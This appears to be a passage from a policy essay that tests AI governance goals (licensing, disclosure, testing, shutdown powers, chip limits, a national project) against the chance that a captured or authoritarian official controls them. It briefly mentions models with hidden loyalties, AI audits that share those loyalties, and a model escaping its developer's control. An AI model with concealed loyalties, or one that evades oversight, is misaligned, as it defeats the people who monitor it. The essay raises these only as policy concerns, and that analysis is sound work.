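The sum in the inner brackets is the average number of successful moves that the autocrat finds. If these moves turn up independently and at random, exp(−(μ₀ + η*xs*)) is the chance that he finds none. μ₀ counts the moves he could make without the standardized system, and η measures how many more he finds as scale and codification grow. Safeguards reduce both μ₀ and η.

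Suppose μ₀ is 0.05, η is 2, and scale and codification are both 0.5. The average number of successful moves is then 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.55, and the chance of at least one is about 42 percent. To keep this chance below 25 percent, a government would have to keep the average below −ln(0.75), or about 0.29. At the same level of codification, it could put no more than about 24 percent of its decisions through the system. If better safeguards cut η from 2 to 1, the limit would rise to about 48 percent.

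### Why more codification can protect and then endanger

Codification makes overt abuse harder, because written criteria and records make violations easier to spot and challenge. It also makes the review more predictable, so what an official learns from one attempt is more useful in the next. Peterson assumes the first effect weakens as codification grows. Basic record-keeping prevents the most blatant abuses, and later paperwork adds less protection.

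We can see how the two effects combine by keeping the numbers above and assuming that overt abuse would succeed 60 percent of the time with no codification and 3 percent with full codification.

| Codification | Overt abuse succeeds | Abuse passes review | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 30% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 42% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 65% | 66% |

When the AI handles 50 percent of decisions, the total danger is lowest at a codification of about 0.29. If it handled only 10 percent, more codification would reduce the danger up to about 0.75, because an autocrat learns less from each attempt when the lesson applies to fewer decisions.

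A government that adopts such a system in good faith would try to maximize

λ*G* − *C* − δΩ*F*

*G* is the system's value in ordinary administration, λ is the pressure on the government to modernize, and *C* is the cost. Ω is the loss if democratic limits on power fail, and *F*, shown in the last column of the table, is the chance that an autocrat brings this about. The final term is a form of expected misuse. If an autocrat has a 10 percent chance of taking over and the loss is 100 points, this term is 4.7 points at a codification of 0.3 and 6.6 points at full codification. Full codification is then worth choosing over 0.3 only if it adds at least 1.9 points to ordinary administration, after costs.

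This is a problem for founders who, like Moe's winners, protect an agency with detailed rules. Such rules work well against a successor who wants to stop the agency from doing its job, because a judge can order him to follow them. They may work less well against a successor who is happy to follow them, because after enough attempts he will know which justifications courts accept.

Peterson proposes separating auditability from standardization, though the two usually come together. Auditability is how easily outsiders can see and challenge what officials did, and in his model increasing it always reduces the danger. Increasing standardization, which is how predictable the line between pass and flag is to insiders, always raises the danger. In the example, an agency with the fullest records but a standardization of 0.3 would face a total danger of about 32 percent, lower than any row in the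 table.

That combination is hard to achieve because a large system needs standard rules to work, and a person whose benefit claim fails on Monday but would have passed on Tuesday has good reason to object. Peterson therefore focuses on who can learn from the review. An agency could keep complete records for courts and auditors while limiting how many drafts a political appointee can test.

Peterson also considers the objection that clearer rules might shrink the contested area itself, which would remove the danger from codification if it happened fast enough. For example, raising codification from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the abuse that passes review if it removed more than half of the contested actions that an autocrat could still exploit. He doubts that it usually would, because rules can make officials consistent without settling the constitutional argument.

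### Why governments do not fully undo crisis systems

When a crisis or a sudden demand for savings raises λ, the government expands the system, and codification rises with it. Safeguards need new laws, independent staff and money, so they usually lag and tend to arrive only after a scandal. Safeguards that make each attempt less productive also matter more as the system grows, because there are more attempts.

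When the pressure ends, a democratic government inherits a running system with records it wants to keep. Peterson assumes that it can no longer shrink the system and can only make the review less standardized, which costs more the larger the system is. He shows that the government may rationally stop this work partway, while the danger is still high.

Suppose the crisis left scale and standardization both at 0.8, so that an autocrat has a 74 percent chance of getting abuse through the review. To lower that chance to 25 percent, the government would have to cut standardization to about 0.15. This example ignores overt abuse and any loss of efficiency, and keeps the earlier 10 percent chance of an autocrat and 100-point loss. If the government loses 12*u*² points by cutting standardization by *u*, it does best to cut it only to about 0.53, which leaves a 59 percent chance of successful abuse.

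At half the cost, the government should instead remove all the standardization, because early cuts achieve less than later ones. Cutting standardization from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the autocrat's chance by about 5 percentage points, while cutting it from 0.25 to 0.15 lowers it by about 11. Peterson writes that the political value of further repair falls as a government proceeds, but his own formula implies that it rises. His result about incomplete repair still holds, because he states it only for cases where the cost is high enough, but it gives less reason to expect half-finished repairs in general. A government might instead do almost nothing because the first steps seem pointless, or finish the repair once it has started.

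### How far to trust Peterson's model

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Peterson's charts are schematic, and the numbers above are invented. If η were 0.2 instead of 2, the 42 percent chance in the first example would drop to about 10 percent. Peterson predicts that after a change of government, agencies with wider and more standardized AI review will produce more actions that pass procedure despite public objections, especially where officials get quick feedback. Testing this would require agencies that differ in their use of AI but are otherwise similar, and few agencies have used such systems long enough to go through a change of government.

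In the model, the system's ordinary benefits are also the same whoever is in charge. That is reasonable for a system that pays pensions on time, which helps people under any government. It is much less reasonable for a system that decides which companies to investigate, because faster decisions are no benefit when the government picks its targets for political reasons. An analyst could adapt the model by estimating the ordinary benefits separately for each controller.

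In Peterson's model, the successor is either a democrat who serves the public or an autocrat. A hostile administration that punishes one company and then loses an election doesn't fit either type, and neither does a captured agency. The model also fixes the chance of an autocrat in advance, so the system can't change it.

The formula's assumption that openings in different parts of the government are independent is also doubtful. Agencies often share tools, and Peterson argues that this makes scale more dangerous than his formula implies, because a trick that works in one office may work in others. Shared tools can increase the damage a trick does, but they don't necessarily increase the chance of finding one, which is what the formula measures. If ten agencies each have an independent 10 percent chance of having a usable weakness, the chance that at least one has it is 65 percent. If all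 ten run identical software, the chance is 10 percent, but the weakness is then in every agency.

The biggest extrapolation is from AI that the government uses to agencies that regulate AI companies. Reviewers under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill might see a few dozen models a year, while a benefits office makes millions of decisions, so a successor would have far fewer chances to experiment with model reviews. But each review would matter much more, and the formula counts only the number of successful moves, not how much harm each one does.

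The easiest idea to transfer is trying several versions until one passes, which does not require AI. The Pentagon did something similar when it labeled Anthropic under two laws at once and one of the labels held up, but the courts took about six months to rule. An official with an internal system that reliably predicted judges' rulings could test hundreds of versions in an afternoon.

Peterson expects the danger to be smaller where AI only advises officials, or where the people who review an action are independent of those who carry it out. An AI regulator might start that way. But a regulator as short of money and experts as CAISSI would be tempted to use a language model to read developers' safety reports and draft its decisions, and its successor would then inherit the kind of system Peterson describes.

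## How can goals be compared when nobody agrees on who will be in charge?

The formulas so far need a probability for each kind of controller, and people who agree about almost everything else may give very different probabilities. Bright Line Watch's experts put the chance of an authoritarian United States in 2032 at 8 or 35 percent, depending on how one reads their answers. A comparison of governance goals therefore has to work without an agreed forecast.

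Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institute that advises governments, have a method for this situation called robust decision making. They use it under "deep uncertainty", when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences and how likely those consequences are. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal protection among the method's uses.

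### Starting from the plan instead of the forecast

Analysts usually predict the future and then pick the best option for it. According to *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), this works when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people argue about the projections and decide nothing, or choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. The RAND method runs the analysis "backward", starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which it would fail.

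First, the decision makers list their goals, their options and the things they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to test each option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Finally, the decision makers weigh the options, often after revising a plan and testing it again. Nobody has to estimate how likely the bad combinations are until the analysts have found them, and that is a much narrower task than predicting what will happen.

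In 2007 RAND tested a plan that a Southern California water wholesaler, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, had drawn up without considering climate change. In 120 of 200 combinations of assumptions, the plan cost at least 20 percent more than the agency's best estimate. The analysts varied six factors, but the high costs came from three of them together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, noticeably less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. A manager who doubted climate change could agree that the plan would fail under these conditions without agreeing that they would occur.

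Another RAND study is a closer precedent for counting who will control an institution. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress passed a law promising to compensate them for very large losses if they offered coverage again. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, Congress wanted to know whether it cost taxpayers money. The answer depended partly on what a future Congress would do for uninsured owners after an attack.

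The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent uncertainty about future politicians, so they assumed that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing. On that assumption, the program cost taxpayers money. The RAND team let the compensation vary from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors. The compensation and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses mattered most. The program saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero, and Congress renewed it.

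### What AI governance comparisons leave fixed

Someone who compares AI governance goals can make the same mistake as the two agencies by assuming that every institution will have a faithful controller. People in this field compare goals across different futures, but they mostly vary the technology and keep the government the same.

In the 2022 Rethink Priorities survey, 107 of the 229 people invited replied. Besides giving their views on the goals, they described their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for getting humanity safely through the arrival of transformative AI. They also estimated when such AI would arrive and how likely an existential catastrophe was. A researcher could use those answers to check whether a goal appealed both to people who expected powerful AI soon and to people who expected it later.

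Rethink Priorities' public description of the survey lists no question about who would run the institutions, and the organization shares a summary of the results only on request. Two respondents might have disagreed about a new regulator because one pictured a careful official and the other a vindictive one. Without a question about who would be in charge, that disagreement looks the same as one about whether regulation works. A member of the survey team also commented later that the survey came before ChatGPT and that readers might now notice odd omissions. It is best read as a record of what specialists wanted before the political fights of 2025 and 2026.

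Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later, which they say "promises to work well in a wide variety of futures." In one of those futures, described by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, the US government takes over the development of advanced AI in a project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Another comes from the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin, who hopes to keep AI development open and decentralized by favoring defensive technologies. Winter and Bullock also consider a future where AI progress stalls and their measures turn out mostly redundant.

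These futures differ a great deal in how AI develops, but the people in charge are much the same in all of them. The authors say they aim to give "democratic governments" as many options as possible. They discuss abuse of power as an objection, but don't include it among the futures in which they test the strategy.

Counting who will control an institution could change how goals compare. Winter and Bullock argue that if Aschenbrenner is right, his project will go better under a government with good information, qualified staff and flexible powers. But the same preparation would also help an authoritarian successor running the project, because whoever is in office at the time can use it.

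Adaptive plans in general have this problem. RAND found that the water agency could cut its 120 high-cost cases to about 30 by keeping the same plan but comparing supply with demand every five years and correcting any large gap. That works because the people checking want the region to have enough water. A bad controller would also adapt his plans to new information, but for his own purposes.

Winter and Bullock argue that, given what is at stake, a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify a measure's cost many times over, even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money is wasted. This calculation leaves out the chance that the measure does harm. If the measure is worth 100 points in the 5 percent of cases where it helps, a 1 percent chance of misuse that does 500 points of harm would cancel the expected gain. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive measures, so they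 presumably mean the argument only for measures unlikely to do harm. But an analyst can't tell which measures those are without considering who might control them.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends robust decision making by name. He argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and that hardly anyone has planned how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. He calls this a "robustness gap". To close it, he proposes a registry run by "a public authority". AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans in advance for how they would respond to each of a set of scenarios.

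The scenarios Mengesha suggests include a cyberattack that undermines safety procedures in biology labs and a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself. All of them are about AI systems causing trouble. He does worry about capture, since companies might try to narrow the list of threats and officials might try to widen it to gain jurisdiction. To address this, he proposes an independent panel with rotating members.

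He does not consider how a hostile administration could use the registry. He suggests that the quality of a company's plan could affect how strictly the company is regulated and whether it can win government contracts. An official who wanted to punish a company could then give its plan a bad grade. Adding scenarios in which the government is the problem could address this danger with fairly little effort. For example, companies could state in advance what they would do if an official ordered them to release a model that had failed its safety tests. But a hostile administration might remove that scenario from the list.

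Smaller studies do the same. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) tests a university's rules against AI that goes from helping with a task to doing it alone, but not against a change in who runs the university.

Researchers have decent reasons to hold the government fixed. They can learn more about whether a policy suits both fast and slow AI progress by changing one thing at a time, and naming a bad successor can make a study look partisan. But with the government fixed, the finding applies only to a government that uses the policy as intended, and readers could easily miss this limit if the author calls the policy "robust" without stating it.

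### Licensing, disclosure or neither

The licensing example shows how the answer can change depending on who is in control. Licensing now has two alternatives: a law that makes developers publish their safety tests and plans, and doing nothing. The values are again invented.

| Controller | Probability | Licensing agency | Disclosure law | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 75% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
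| Captured | 15% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Authoritarian successor | 10% | −30 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0 |

Under a faithful controller, the disclosure law does half as much good as the agency because nobody can use it to stop a dangerous release. Under a captured controller, the law does slightly better than the agency because outsiders can still read what companies publish. An authoritarian successor gains very little from the law, and what companies have already published keeps some of its value.

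Licensing wins narrowly on expected value. An analyst who distrusts all the probabilities can instead use the worst-case rule, which ignores them and chooses the option whose worst result is the least bad. The worst results are −30 for licensing, 1 for disclosure and 0 for doing nothing, so disclosure wins.

Minimax regret is less pessimistic. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option under the same controller. Under a faithful controller, for example, the best option is worth 10 and disclosure is worth 5, so disclosure has a regret of 5. The analyst finds each option's largest regret across the possible controllers and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

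| Controller | Regret: licensing | Regret: disclosure | Regret: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Captured | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Authoritarian successor | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest regret | 31 | 5 | 10 |

Disclosure wins again because its largest regret, the most anyone can lose by choosing it, is 5 points. This holds even with the lower estimate from the earlier calculation, in which licensing adds 9 points of harm under an authoritarian successor instead of 30. Licensing's largest regret would then be 10 points, and it would win only if the added harm were below 4.

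The two rules give the same answer here, but they can differ because only minimax regret counts missed benefits. If a faithful licensing agency were worth 1,000 points because it prevented a catastrophe, disclosure would have a regret of 995 and minimax regret would favor licensing, while the worst-case rule would still favor disclosure. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) sets out the conditions under which such measures give the same or different results, and tests them on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. An analyst who calls a goal robust should therefore say which measure the claim depends on.

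Neither rule depends on how likely the authoritarian successor is. The results would be the same if his chance of taking charge were one in a million, and few people would give up half the benefit of an agency to avoid a risk that small.

Doing nothing is never the best choice in this example because disclosure is better whoever is in control. People who prefer to do nothing would dispute the numbers. They might say that writing the reports costs more than the reports are worth, or that a disclosure law makes it easier to pass a licensing law later.

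### The probability at which the answer changes

An analyst can work out how likely the authoritarian successor has to be before the best option changes, rather than relying on a single forecast or using none. This probability is a switch point, like the break-even probability calculated earlier for choosing between licensing and doing nothing.

Let *a* be the probability of an authoritarian successor and keep the chance of capture at 15 percent, so the chance of a faithful controller is 0.85 − *a*. The expected values are then

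licensing = 8.8 − 40*a*

disclosure = 4.7 − 4*a*

The two values are equal when 36*a* = 4.1, so disclosure has the higher value once *a* exceeds about 11 percent. If licensing adds only 9 points of harm, its value becomes 8.8 − 19*a*, and the threshold rises to about 27 percent.

Licensing was better than doing nothing up to an authoritarian probability of 22 percent, or 46 percent at the lower estimate of harm. So between 11 and 22 percent, a licensing agency can be better than doing nothing and still be the wrong choice. Bright Line Watch's figures of 8 and 35 percent are both below 46 percent, but they fall on opposite sides of the switch point at either estimate of harm.

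The chance of capture is just as uncertain, and changing it moves the switch point.

| Chance of capture | Switch point if licensing adds 30 points of harm | If it adds 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 33% |
| 15% | 11% | 27% |
| 30% | 9% | 21% |
| 50% | 6% | 13% |

In the middle column, one more percentage point of authoritarian risk hurts licensing as much as six more points of capture risk. An analyst with limited time should therefore work on the estimate of authoritarian risk first, unless the range of plausible capture rates is very wide.

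RAND researchers draw this kind of result as a map. Lempert (2020) shows one, from work by his colleague Bloom, with the probability of "business as usual" on one axis and the probability of a scenario that calls for drastic change on the other. The map marks one region where current management alone is best and another where transformative policies may be needed. Readers can find their own expectations on the map and see which strategy those expectations favor.

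### Why a threshold is easier to debate

To use a switch point, people only have to say which side of it they are on. At the higher estimate of harm, the switch point is 11 percent. Someone who puts the chance of an authoritarian successor at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 8 percent would both choose licensing, so they can stop arguing about the forecast. If a third person puts the chance at 20 percent, the group disagrees about whether it is above 11 percent, and can ask what evidence would move somebody across that line.

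Publishing a threshold also avoids accusing anyone. A published forecast that the next president has a 15 percent chance of ending free elections sounds like an attack on a party, and half the audience may stop reading there. The 11 percent figure describes the agency, not the successor's party. A Democrat and a Republican can each compare it with the risk they see in the successor they fear, so they use the same test even if they reach different answers.

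Opponents of a policy often find it easier to cast doubt on a forecast than to argue against the policy. They gain less by doing so when the recommendation is the same for any forecast below 11 percent.

Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, extends the idea to ethical disagreements. He suggests starting from a wide range of views, finding which combinations of them change the ranking of the options, and looking for actions that do well across many of those views. In the licensing example, people might disagree about how much worse censorship is than a cyberattack. As with the probabilities, the analyst could work out how much worse censorship would have to be to change the choice.

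Mistakes about the probability also lose little when it is close to a switch point. If the true probability is 12 percent and the government chooses licensing, it loses only about 0.2 points compared with disclosure. If the true probability is 35 percent, it loses 8.5. So people who disagree about whether the chance is 10 or 12 percent needn't spend much time on it when comparing average results. But the worst result is still 31 points worse with licensing.

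The threshold still depends on guessed values. Cutting the added harm from 30 to 9 more than doubled the threshold, and an advocate could choose values that produce the threshold he wants. In practice, the argument will probably shift to the size of the added harm, but people can at least examine a bill's powers more closely than a future president.

### Results depend on who writes the list

So far only a few numbers have changed at a time. A small version of RAND's method would vary several together. Suppose the chance of an authoritarian successor could be 2, 10 or 30 percent, licensing could add 9, 30 or 100 points of harm, and a faithful licensing agency could be worth 10 points, or 6 if the government could do much of the agency's work under existing laws. These values combine into 18 futures. The chance of capture stays at 15 percent, and the disclosure law keeps its values.

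| Chance of authoritarian successor | Licensing beats disclosure if a faithful agency is worth 10 | If it is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | At all three levels of harm | At 9 and 30 |
| 10% | At 9 and 30 | Never |
| 30% | Never | Never |

Licensing wins in 7 of the 18 futures. It always loses when the authoritarian chance is 30 percent, and at 10 percent it wins only with the higher benefit and an added harm of no more than 30. A legislator would learn more from that pattern than from the share of wins, which is easy to manipulate. Without any change to the agency, the analyst could raise the share to 7 of 12 by dropping the 30 percent row as too alarming, or lower it to 7 of 24 by adding a row for 50 percent. The share is also not a probability, because nobody has said that the 18 futures are equally likely.

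Water planners have the same difficulty. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) note in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* that earlier studies had observed that the choice of scenarios might affect how robust a system appears. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* tests this on a river basin in Tanzania. The researchers searched for robust designs several times, using a different group of climate scenarios each time, and the designs differed in important ways. Climate scenarios at least come from physical models. No such model exists for who will next control a testing agency, so the analyst's own fears and loyalties have more influence on the list of possible controllers.

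Leaving out one possible controller can change the answer. Removing the authoritarian successor from the regret table lowers the largest regret for licensing from 31 to 1. Disclosure still has a regret of 5, so licensing now ranks first.

Adding one extreme scenario can change the answer too. Suppose a supporter of licensing adds a future with a faithful controller and a catastrophic model that only a licensing agency could reliably stop, where licensing is worth 60 points and disclosure 10. Disclosure's largest regret is now 50, compared with 31 for licensing, so licensing wins. An opponent could reply with a future in which a successor uses the agency to make his rule permanent, a loss of 500 points, and disclosure would win again. The result under minimax regret therefore depends on who thinks of the most extreme plausible future, and deciding what is plausible requires a judgment about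 probability, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

The worst-case rule has a similar problem, and its answer also depends on what the numbers measure. The table shows the difference each option makes, but most people would apply the rule to how bad the world actually gets. Suppose the catastrophic model does 100 points of harm if the government does nothing, 90 with disclosure and 40 with licensing. The worst future with disclosure is then −90. At the lower estimate of added harm, an authoritarian successor with a licensing agency does 30 points of harm in all, so the worst future with licensing is −40 and the rule favors licensing. Applied to the differences, it still favors disclosure. Minimax regret gives the same answer either way, because it only compares options within the same future.

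But regret can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose licensing adds only 3 points of harm under an authoritarian successor. Its largest regret is then 4, against 5 for disclosure, so licensing wins. Now suppose someone proposes a fund to help opposition parties keep their own AI systems, worth 6 points under an authoritarian successor and nothing otherwise. The fund loses because it has a regret of 10 under a faithful controller. But it raises the largest regret for licensing to 9 and leaves disclosure at 5, so disclosure now wins. A group could therefore defeat a licensing bill by adding a proposal that it never expected to pass.

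Analysts can limit these problems by letting people who disagree write the list of possible successors together. In RAND's process, the parties to a decision start by defining the goals and uncertainties, and Lempert and colleagues report that the water agency's revised plan won support even from people who doubted climate change. For an AI agency, each party could add the successor it fears most, and the analyst could then show which options do acceptably under each one. The parties would still have to agree on how extreme a successor can be and still belong on the list. That requires some view of how likely such a successor is, but a rough one is often enough. If an analyst knows only that the chance is well under 11 percent, or well over 27 percent, they can already tell which option has the higher expected value at both estimates of harm.

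## Which AI governance goals still look robust?

Nobody has measured what real governance goals are worth, so they can't be scored in points like the licensing agency in the example. An analyst can still ask what each goal would give a bad controller that he couldn't already get. Here a goal moves "down" if it ranks lower than it would if a faithful controller were guaranteed, and "up" if it ranks higher. A goal can move up without becoming more useful if the goals above it fall.

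As of December 2026, most binding AI rules come from US states or Europe. The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September relies mainly on voluntary steps, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Publishing, reporting and suing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, post a report on each new model, send the state summaries of their risk assessments and report serious incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act will require the same framework and model reports from January 1, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Illinois' SB 315 starts at the same time and imposes similar duties, plus independent audits (The Paypers,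 *New York RAISE Act*).

Public disclosure moves up because the published part of these laws gives a bad controller very little, since everyone else can read it too. He does get to choose whom to sue. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, only the attorney general can bring a case, and a vindictive one might stretch the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk to cover a company's criticism of him. But the act protects reasonable statements made in good faith, and the largest fine for a violation is $3 million, at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for the companies it covers. Even before the act, state attorneys general could sue companies for misleading the public.

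Disclosure moves up partly because it gives officials so little power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to depend on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. But officials who lack the power to check a company's claims also can't harass it with inspections. Audits like those in Illinois would make disclosure more useful under a faithful controller, but they would also give someone a reason to enter the company, which an unfaithful controller could abuse.

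One clause of New York's law goes beyond disclosure. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file, and the state office can require any information it wants in that statement. The office is not supposed to judge the model, but an official could delay a company by repeatedly asking for more documents. Legislators could remove most of this danger by listing in the law everything the statement must contain.

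Confidential reports carry more risk than published ones. Under the RAISE Act, every three months large developers will normally send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public can't request these summaries, and the office may share them with other government bodies at its discretion. A bad controller would learn from them which company is ahead and which is in trouble. A captured office could also ignore a worrying report without anyone outside noticing. A president would gain less from the summaries than a governor would, because the voluntary framework in Trump's June order already contemplates government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to MeriTalk.

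On balance, confidential reporting remains about as good a goal once we count who will control the institution. It would look better if the opposition received the reports too. In their Forethought report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing such information with lawmakers from all major parties. New York will do a weak version of this from 2028, when the office will send leaders of both parties an annual report, but its information about incidents will be anonymous.

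Whistleblower protection ranks higher because it gives power to employees. Winter and Bullock point out that SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, but its House version has been in committee since May 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

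The weak point is the office that receives the complaint. Winter and Bullock want disclosures to go to a designated federal agency that can handle secrets. An engineer who discovered that her company had built a model with a hidden loyalty to the president would then have to tell one of his appointees, who would also learn her name. Letting her choose between an agency, a congressional committee and a state attorney general would be a simple fix, though trade secrets would have more ways to leak. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* similarly recommends letting whistleblowers in national security talk to Congress.

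Liability law also moves up. A bad controller gains little from it, because the injured start the cases and judges and juries decide them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat floated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The RAISE Act, by contrast, rules out private lawsuits over violations, so a passive attorney general would be enough to make its duties optional. A bad controller could take liability away with the help of Congress, which in 2008 shielded phone companies from lawsuits over their part in warrantless wiretapping. Liability also has a more basic limit under any controller, because it pays people after the harm and no developer has enough money to pay for a pandemic.

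### Testing, blocking and shutting down

Even a testing institute with no power over releases gives whoever controls it early access to new models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted bodies to avoid that kind of exclusive access. On that view, it matters a lot where the testers work and whether anyone else tests the same model.

Several proposals would expand federal testing. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that envisions a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Gottheimer, whose bill relies on the NSA, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. New York is setting up a center at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced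 models independently, with $55 million in donations and capital. Britain's institute has tested models jointly with the American one.

Even after counting who will control the institution, testing AI systems looks about as good a goal as it did before. It would look better if there were a second tester that could publish its findings. The best evidence is the US AI Safety Institute's change of purpose in 2025, which did little harm, though that is a single case.

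The power to approve or block a release looks less robust once we count who will control it. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure is no longer enough and that government should be able to block a model after outside testing, much as aviation regulators can ground a plane. He would limit the power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other dangers, with protections against political favoritism. His company would have to pass the tests, perhaps more easily than a smaller rival, so he is not a neutral judge. He has also seen how a hostile government department can harm a company. The list of dangers does limit the power, but "loss of control" is vague enough that a determined official could stretch it.

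Europe already has a blocking power. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A hostile EU official could threaten developers with far more than a hostile New York State official could.

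But the developer can release the model without asking the Commission first. If the Commission objects, it has to act openly and defend its decision before the EU's judges. When a law requires approval before release, an official can do harm by doing nothing. Considering who will control the institution therefore weakens the case for blocking after release less than the case for licensing. Blocking after release also does less good, because a recall can't retrieve a model that thieves or customers have already copied.

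Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about seizures of power more than most, yet they suggest that regulation could require approval for certain dangerous developments. Without that requirement, the head of an AI company, who is one of the people they fear could seize power, decides alone. An analyst who considers only the risk of bad officials will rate approval powers too low.

Emergency powers look even less robust. Winter and Bullock say these powers were a central focus of AI governance for years because the executive would need to act quickly against an escaped model or an AI-designed weapon. They left wider emergency powers off their own list because of the risk of abuse.

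The AI Kill Switch Act contains two goals that should be ranked separately. One requires companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems, which gives a bad official almost no power. The other lets Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the maximum rate, a company that held out for six months, about as long as Anthropic waited for a ruling, would owe about $3.6 billion, so few companies would wait that long.

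Existing laws let a president pressure a company in a claimed emergency, but the power to order a particular model off the market would be new. The bill would also do less good than its name suggests, because it covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast asks whether it would even cover an incident like the July breach of Hugging Face, which began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

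### Chips, a national project and an international body

A government can also control AI through the chips it runs on. Lau and colleagues report that in the fall of 2026 lawmakers from both parties tried to attach chip export rules to the annual defense bill, and that Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. If bad leaders came to control the government, location checks on exported chips would show them where foreign data centers are, which would not help them much against opponents at home.

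Remote limits are a separate goal from location checks, and they fall close to the bottom of the ranking while location checks keep their place. If a chip will slow down or stop on command, whoever can send the command can switch off a newspaper's AI system, or a state government's. No existing law gives a president a similar power, so nearly all of that power would be new. Repealing the law that required remote limits would not remove the mechanism from chips already in use, and a foreign hacker might also learn to send the command.

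The evidence on chips concerns capture more than tyranny. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Records showed that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including two companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though none of the chips had shipped by May. This is suspicious but doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because the department may have thought the sales were justified.

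A single national project, which would merge the leading developers under government direction, falls furthest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that when several developers are at a similar level, one company's AI can monitor another's. With only one developer, outsiders know too little to detect hidden loyalties in its models, and the project's own audits might rely on AI systems that share those loyalties. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to let anyone else use its best systems. A bad controller would gain sole access to the most capable AI in the country, which he could not get any other way.

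The same report acknowledges that a single project could slow a dangerous race and protect models better from theft. It recommends avoiding one unless it is needed to reduce other risks, and preparing safeguards in case it happens. Forethought's policy post adds that officials will probably design any such project in a crisis, when people use whatever plan exists. It recommends having a plan ready that includes outside audits, several governing bodies and an expiry date.

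Whether an international body still looks like a robust goal depends on its powers. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would coordinate safety rules, share chips and require members to reject AI-powered repression. Because each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, a bad government would gain little from the coalition beyond information and some respectability. This kind of coordination therefore ranks higher once we consider who might control it. A body that could inspect data centers or order shutdowns looks less robust, because its strongest member might end up controlling it.

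Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States agreed not to use the atomic bomb without each other's consent. In 1946 the McMahon Act improved one check on whoever controlled the American bomb by moving control of atomic energy from the military to civilians. But the act also stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, which helped to end the check that British consent had provided. By 1948 Britain had given up its say over the bomb.

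### Two policy lists and the people they fear

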